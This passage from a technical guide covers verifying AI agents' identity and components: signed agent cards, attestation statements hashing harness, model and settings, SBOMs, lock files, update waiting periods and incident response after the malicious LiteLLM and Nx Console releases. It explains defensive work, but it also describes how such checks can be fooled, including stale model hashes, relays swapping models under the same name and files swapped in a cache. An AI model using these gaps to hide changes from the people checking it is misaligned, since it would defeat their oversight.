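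In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), invites comments on a rolling basis.

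### A supplier's agent with a valid card

A company that deals with another company's agent therefore can't expect much help from NIST's project at first. Suppose a buyer orders parts through a supplier's agent, which quotes prices and accepts orders. The buyer's software fetches the agent's card, which lists its version as 2.3.0, and verifies the card's signature with a key the supplier provided with their contract.

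The valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key approved this card and that nobody has altered it since. The card also gives the buyer the address to use, and TLS will confirm that the server there holds a certificate for the supplier's domain.

That morning, however, the supplier had moved the agent to a cheaper model. The buyer can't tell from the card that anything changed, or whether the new model follows the same instructions and price limits. Tests that the buyer ran last week may no longer apply. The other kinds of evidence would help only in some cases:

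| Evidence | What the buyer sees after the change |
|---|---|
| Signed A2A card | The same card with a valid signature |
| Signed web requests | The same address and key |
| ANS name, if the supplier registers the change | A new version number, but not necessarily what changed |
| ANS name, if the supplier doesn't register it | Version 2.3.0, as before |

For a routine order, the buyer needs to know that the supplier will honour the price, but may not need to know which model wrote the quote. The card's signature doesn't cover the quote, so the buyer should ask the supplier to sign each quote and accepted order as well. The model matters more if the buyer has relied on an audit of the agent or sends it confidential drawings. In that case, the contract should require notice before a model change so the buyer can repeat its tests.

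### One statement for harness, model and settings

Researchers have proposed statements that would reveal such a change. In simplified form:

```
parts     = H(harness), H(model), H(settings), H(tools)
statement = parts, nonce, time, Sign( key, parts ‖ nonce ‖ time )
```

The buyer sends a random number, called a nonce, so that the supplier cannot replay an old statement. The hashes are separate, so the buyer could see that only the model had changed.

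But a supplier that makes the statement itself can put an old model hash into a new statement. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) has this limitation. It proposes an address that returns signed details of an agent's provider, model and version in reply to a nonce, but the nonce proves only that the reply is recent. A supplier that rents its model through an API has no weights to hash. It can hash the model's name, but that hash stays the same if a relay substitutes another model under that name or an update keeps the name.

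*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) puts the check in a separate monitor. Just before the agent calls its model, the monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses the request if anything differs. It identifies tools by module and function name, so altered code under the same name might pass. The system is a simulation. Its checks are unsigned and run once, when a request enters the network, and they don't measure the agent's program files or the machine it runs on.

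Two other proposals rely on chip-signed measurements, so the buyer doesn't have to take the supplier's word. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, whose report covers the agent's code, the program that coordinates it, the models and any small files that adjust them. After each run, Omega adds measurements of the user's input, the user's policy and the result. Omega's report is the most complete of these statements, but Omega must be able to measure the machine running the model, so it can't cover a model behind an ordinary API.

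*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) links the record of an agent's action to the state of the machine. A security chip signs a hash of the recorded outcome together with measurements that include the model. In a small experiment, changing the model's measurement made the record show as "Contested" instead of passing. The experiment used a stand-in value for the model and an invented action, so it tested the link between the record and the measurements, not a working agent.

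For models behind an API, the provider is better placed to sign than the supplier. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' output. When a customer sends Claude's reasoning back in a later request, Anthropic checks the signature to confirm that Claude wrote it. But only the provider can verify these signatures. If anyone could verify them, and if they covered the answer and the exact model name, the supplier could forward one to the buyer, who would then have to trust the provider but not the supplier or any relay in between.

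### The burden of frequent changes

Agents change so often that a combined statement could go out of date within a day. Judging by its version numbers, Claude Code had about one release a day in summer 2026, not counting changes to models, prompts and add-ons. Under ANS, even a one-line fix requires a new key, a domain check, a certificate and updated DNS records.

Courtney and colleagues reply that their software reduces all this to one command. Omega saves work by reusing earlier measurements and measuring only the new parts. Both approaches deal fairly well with the work of producing a statement, but the buyer still has to decide whether to accept each new version. Refusing every unfamiliar hash will stop orders after routine updates, while accepting every hash the supplier signs gives the buyer little beyond a record.

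Separate hashes would let the buyer automatically accept a new harness version signed by the supplier, but pause large orders when the model or system prompt changes. The buyer would also need a fresh statement for each important order, because a check made only at the first connection would miss later changes.

### Privacy

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A website learns only which company runs the agents if they all sign with the same key, but if each user's agent has its own key, websites can compare keys and follow one person from site to site. NIST's advice to tie an agent's credentials to its user makes the agent's actions easier to trace, but it could also make the user easier to track across sites.

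Meunier and Major's draft doesn't authenticate human users, and it lets operators move to a new address or choose not to sign. That freedom will be less useful if popular websites begin to reject unsigned agents.

Selective disclosure is a more technical reply, which IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) applies to agent cards. The issuer signs a hash of each field instead of the field itself:

```
digest = H( random value ‖ field name ‖ field value )
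```

The agent then reveals the random value and contents of only the fields the other side needs. The random value keeps outsiders from guessing the hidden fields, as it does in a commitment to secret weights. Selective disclosure also helps a supplier that treats its choice of model as a trade secret. If the supplier keeps the same random value until the model changes, the buyer can see that the model has changed without learning either model's name.

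Two websites can track an agent that shows them the same signed card, even if it reveals different fields to each, because they can match the card's signature. To prevent this, the agent needs a separately signed copy of the card for each website, with new random values and a new key.

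## Updating safely and tracing a bad release

An agent that passes every check today can become unsafe with its next update. When news of a bad release comes out, the developer needs to know whether she ran that version, on which machine and when. She can find out quickly only if she has already been recording this information.

### A component that users had not chosen

The record has to include software that was installed automatically, as well as the add-ons she picked herself. On 24 March 2026, before the October attack on the same project, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. They stole cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and tool servers could have installed these versions automatically if they depended on LiteLLM without pinning a version.

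The attack came to light because of a bug in the malware. At the company FutureSearch, an add-on running inside Cursor installed version 1.82.8 as a dependency. The malware then kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the source repository had no tag for this version. A missing tag was also a warning sign in the attack on Microsoft's toolkit.

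In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner. Their build system installed it without pinning its version, the same mistake many of their users made. They believe a compromised copy of the scanner ran where it could read their long-lived publishing credentials.

LiteLLM estimates that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and counted over 119,000 downloads of those versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, so PyPI's longer period fits the download count better. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they were affected. When accounts differ, the developer should search the longest period.

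### Lock files

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time did not pin a version, so they fetched the latest one. A lock file made before the attack would have kept those users on an earlier version. Lock files also fix the versions of indirect dependencies, and LiteLLM reached FutureSearch as an indirect dependency. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies.

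`pip freeze` records only package names and versions, so PyPI warns that it doesn't make a lock file. `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` also record hashes.

If a team keeps its lock file in Git, the file's history shows when each version entered and left the project. For a Python project that uses uv, `git log -p uv.lock` displays these changes. The history records the versions the project specified, which may differ from what each machine installed. A colleague may have ignored the lock file, and the file doesn't cover tool servers that start outside the project.

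A project's lock file doesn't cover a skill's scripts either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company SafeDep, in which a script named a package without pinning its version. When a reviewer read the script, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. An attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it at the next run without any change to the skill's files. The skill's author could prevent this with almost no effort by supplying a lock file with the skill.

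### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components and versions. The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP. Both can store standard package identifiers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the public database entry for the March attack, lists LiteLLM's identifier as `pkg:pypi/litellm`, so a company can search all its SBOMs for the two bad versions of that package.

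Both formats also cover AI models and datasets. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has a profile for each and can record a model's training and test datasets. CycloneDX 1.5, released in 2023, added component types for models and data, as well as fields for a model card, which summarizes a model's intended use, test results and limits.

An entry for the Granite model on the developer's own server could list IBM as the producer, the exact version and the hash of every weight file. For Claude, she can record only the model name she requested and the address she sent the request to.

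### A sample inventory

An SBOM usually describes a product, not its installation on a particular computer. To find out where a bad version ran, the developer has to add the machine and the times. Here is an invented record for her laptop in March 2026:

| Part | Version | Hash or commit | Brought in by | Present (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extension | 2.1.80 | SHA-256 7e02... | Developer | From 20 March, 08:10 |
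| `example-review` plugin | 2.3.0 | Commit 41d7... | Developer | From 2 March, 14:30 |
| `example-tracker` tool server | 0.9.1 | SHA-256 b83c... | Developer | From 24 March, 11:05 |
| `pkg:pypi/litellm` | 1.82.8 | Unknown | `example-tracker` | 24 March, 11:05 to 25 March, 09:20 |
| User settings file | – | SHA-256 60fd... | Developer | From 2 March, 14:42 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, as requested | None available | Settings file | From 2 March, 14:42 |

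A search of the record for LiteLLM 1.82.8 shows that this laptop had it for about 22 hours and that the bug-tracker server installed it, although the developer had never asked for LiteLLM. The record has to keep old rows because by 26 March a list of installed packages would no longer include the bad version.

The inventory doesn't show whether the parts are genuine. The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace would have appeared in it under Anthropic's name with a plausible version number. To check whether a part is genuine, she needs reference hashes, such as those LiteLLM published for earlier releases after comparing their contents with the source code.

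### Official requirements

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published on 29 July with 17 partner agencies, replaces guidance from 2021. It lists 17 data fields:

- **For each component:** producer, name, version, identifiers, hash value, hash algorithm, licence and dependency relationships.
- **For the SBOM itself:** author, author's signature, version, timestamp, format name and version, the name and version of the tool that made it, and the stage of development at which the author made it.

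The new fields include the hashes, licence and signature. Authors should mark any value they don't know as unknown, as in the LiteLLM row above. The document creates no new legal requirements.

CISA wants an SBOM to include indirect dependencies at every level, so that users can safely conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component doesn't affect them. But CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code, so an SBOM could meet the guidance and still omit a skill that consists only of written instructions.

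The author's signature doesn't show that the list is accurate or complete. CISA treats these as separate questions, and suggests tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components.

CISA and its G7 counterparts published minimum elements for AI systems in May 2026. These include details of models, datasets, providers and licences, but CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) notes that the elements are not mandatory.

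The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does impose duties on manufacturers. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the two main dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report certain vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other obligations, including the SBOM |

The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before the Act applied, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026).

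The SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover "at least the top-level dependencies", as noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. This minimum is much weaker than CISA's recommendation. A manufacturer could meet it without listing LiteLLM if LiteLLM was a dependency of another component. The Act also doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, so the developer may have to ask for one or make her own.

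### The Nx Console extension

Automatic updates can install a bad release before anyone has time to warn users. On 18 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 18.95.0, of Nx Console, an editor extension for managing software projects. It stole credentials and installed a backdoor. It was on Microsoft's marketplace from 12:30 to 12:48 UTC and on Open VSX from 12:33 to 13:09 UTC.

*Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), the makers' account, states in its summary that Microsoft's marketplace carried the version for about 11 minutes, but according to its timeline, that count starts when a maintainer received an email about the upload. Microsoft emails publishers about every release, and the maintainer noticed that nobody had planned this release. Open VSX sends no such email, so the extension stayed there longer.

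Microsoft counted 28 installs and Open VSX 41 downloads, while Nx recorded about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. One machine can activate an extension several times, so there were probably fewer than 6,000 victims. But Hsu suspects Microsoft's figure may leave out updates, and most users of an established extension would have received the version that way. He advises everyone who had automatic updates on during those 39 minutes to assume the attacker compromised their machine.

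The attack began a week earlier with another bad release. On 11 May a contributor to Nx installed a malicious package from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, 77 minutes after the attacker published it. The package had valid npm provenance. It stole the contributor's GitHub credential, which the attacker later used to publish the extension.

The project the contributor was working on had a rule against installing any package less than seven days old. The rule would have blocked this package, but it works only in version 10.16 or later of the installer pnpm, and the project used version 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning. Anyone who relies on a waiting period should test it by trying to install a package published that day.

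### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives other people time to find and remove a malicious release before the user's software installs it. The rules differ between tools:

| Tool | Default wait | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code extensions | 2 hours | Only automatic updates; Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI are exempt |
| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | The user can exempt chosen packages |
| npm | None | The user can set one |
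| pip and uv | None | The user can set one |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update service | 3 days | Security updates are exempt |

These settings come mostly from *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), and the defaults for pnpm and npm from blog.stephane-robert.info. VS Code added its delay, which GitHub (2026) calls a "safety buffer", shortly after the Nx attack. The delay applies when the developer's Claude Code extension updates automatically, but not when she clicks the update button or installs it for the first time. She can lengthen the delay with `extensions.autoUpdateDelay`. Teams using Cursor can also delay new installations, according to a forum reply to jsimecek in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*.

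InfoQ (2026) quotes a popular complaint that two hours is "not nearly enough". The attacks on agents and their components give some support to this:

| Malicious release | Time before removal or public warning | Would 2 hours have been enough? | 24 hours? | 7 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, on Microsoft's marketplace | 18 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's `agent-framework` | 39 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
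| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | No | Probably | Probably |
| `postmark-mcp` | About 9 days | No | No | No |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | About 3 weeks | No | No | No |

In these cases, waiting seven days would have stopped no more attacks than waiting one. But these are a few well-known incidents, and another set supports a longer wait. William Woodruff, who popularised the idea of waiting, looked at ten attacks on open-source software and found that eight lasted less than a week.

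The entry for Cursor is uncertain because the attacker replaced files in a cache. A waiting period relies on the recorded publication date, so it can't stop someone who puts a bad file under an older version's name and date. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI has made a related trick harder by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old.

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes Cal Paterson's objection that people who observe a waiting period are using everyone else as unpaid testers. Woodruff replies that these people rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly.

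There is evidence both for and against waiting before installing updates. A publisher's email exposed the malicious Nx Console release, so its discovery didn't depend on a victim. But FutureSearch found the malicious LiteLLM release because the malware had crashed one of its machines. If everyone waited to update, a similar release might go undetected for longer.

Paterson would prefer registries to hold every new release for a while before distributing it. During that time, researchers could scan it and maintainers could notice an upload they hadn't made. The delay would also protect users who never change a setting. Woodruff agrees this would be better but thinks it will be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

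### The cost of late security fixes

A waiting period also delays fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. Dependabot therefore skips the wait for security updates, but this only works if the update is identified as a security fix. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell without mentioning it in the release notes, so a tool that relied on security notices would have delayed that fix like any other update.

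No published study appears to measure both the attacks that delaying updates prevents and the harm from late fixes. Two recent studies cover parts of the question.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them set a waiting period, most commonly seven days. Security was a reason in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could find one. They didn't measure whether these projects avoided any attacks or suffered from late fixes.

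*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed security flaws:

| Use of Dependabot | More than 30 days late | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 52.9% |
| Security updates only | 63.8% | 46.9% |
| Updates for every new version | 42.3% | 31.0% |

Most projects without automatic updates took over a month to get fixes, so turning updates on and waiting a few days would probably be faster. The study can't prove that Dependabot caused the difference, since well-maintained projects may be more likely to use it. Someone who already updates every day would lose real protection by waiting seven days.

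Automatic updates delayed by one to three days seem a reasonable compromise for the developer. She should also follow security notices for the agent and its add-ons, and install urgent fixes by hand after checking their signature or provenance. Software that anyone on the internet can reach needs fixes faster than a plugin that only she uses.

### What to do after a bad release

1. **Establish exposure by version and time.** Search the inventory, lock files, build logs and container images for the affected versions. The version installed now isn't enough, because an automatic update may already have replaced the bad one. Convert the maker's times to the time zone of your own logs. Check the search tool's limits as well. The scripts on LiteLLM's page stop at 12:44 UTC by default, which misses roughly the last half hour of the exposure that PyPI measured. Search again when the maker updates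 its notice, since first notices often omit a version.

2. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from every network and stop using the agent. If someone will investigate, save the logs and suspicious files before deleting anything. Isolation stops further theft but can't recover what has already gone. In the Nx case the attacker was using the stolen credential within 74 seconds, so if a second person is available, they should start on the fourth step at once.

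3. **Remove what uninstalling leaves behind.** The malicious LiteLLM and Nx Console both installed backdoors outside their own folders, and removing the package or extension doesn't remove these. LiteLLM 1.82.8 also added a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which ran whenever Python started. Installers keep copies of downloads, so FutureSearch recommends clearing their caches to prevent the same bad file from being installed again. On a cluster of servers, the malware may have spread to other machines. The makers publish lists of files to look for, but a list covers only what investigators have found. Erasing the machine and reinstalling its operating system is safer, and Hsu suggests considering it.

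4. **Replace credentials from a clean machine.** If she creates new keys on the infected computer, the malware can steal those too. Start with credentials that can publish software or create other credentials, then replace cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and the keys for model providers. Revoke each old one too, since an unrevoked key led to LiteLLM's October attack. Then check each account's activity since the first possible exposure. The Nx attacker used the contributor's credential for about five days, and the evidence was in GitHub's logs all that time.

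5. **Verify the reinstalled agent.** Repeat the original checks on the installer's source and signature, the add-ons' commits and the address in `/status`. Compare settings and instruction files with copies saved before the exposure. A backup made after the bad release may contain the attacker's changes, so don't restore these files from it. Record the new versions, hashes and installation times in the inventory before using the agent again.
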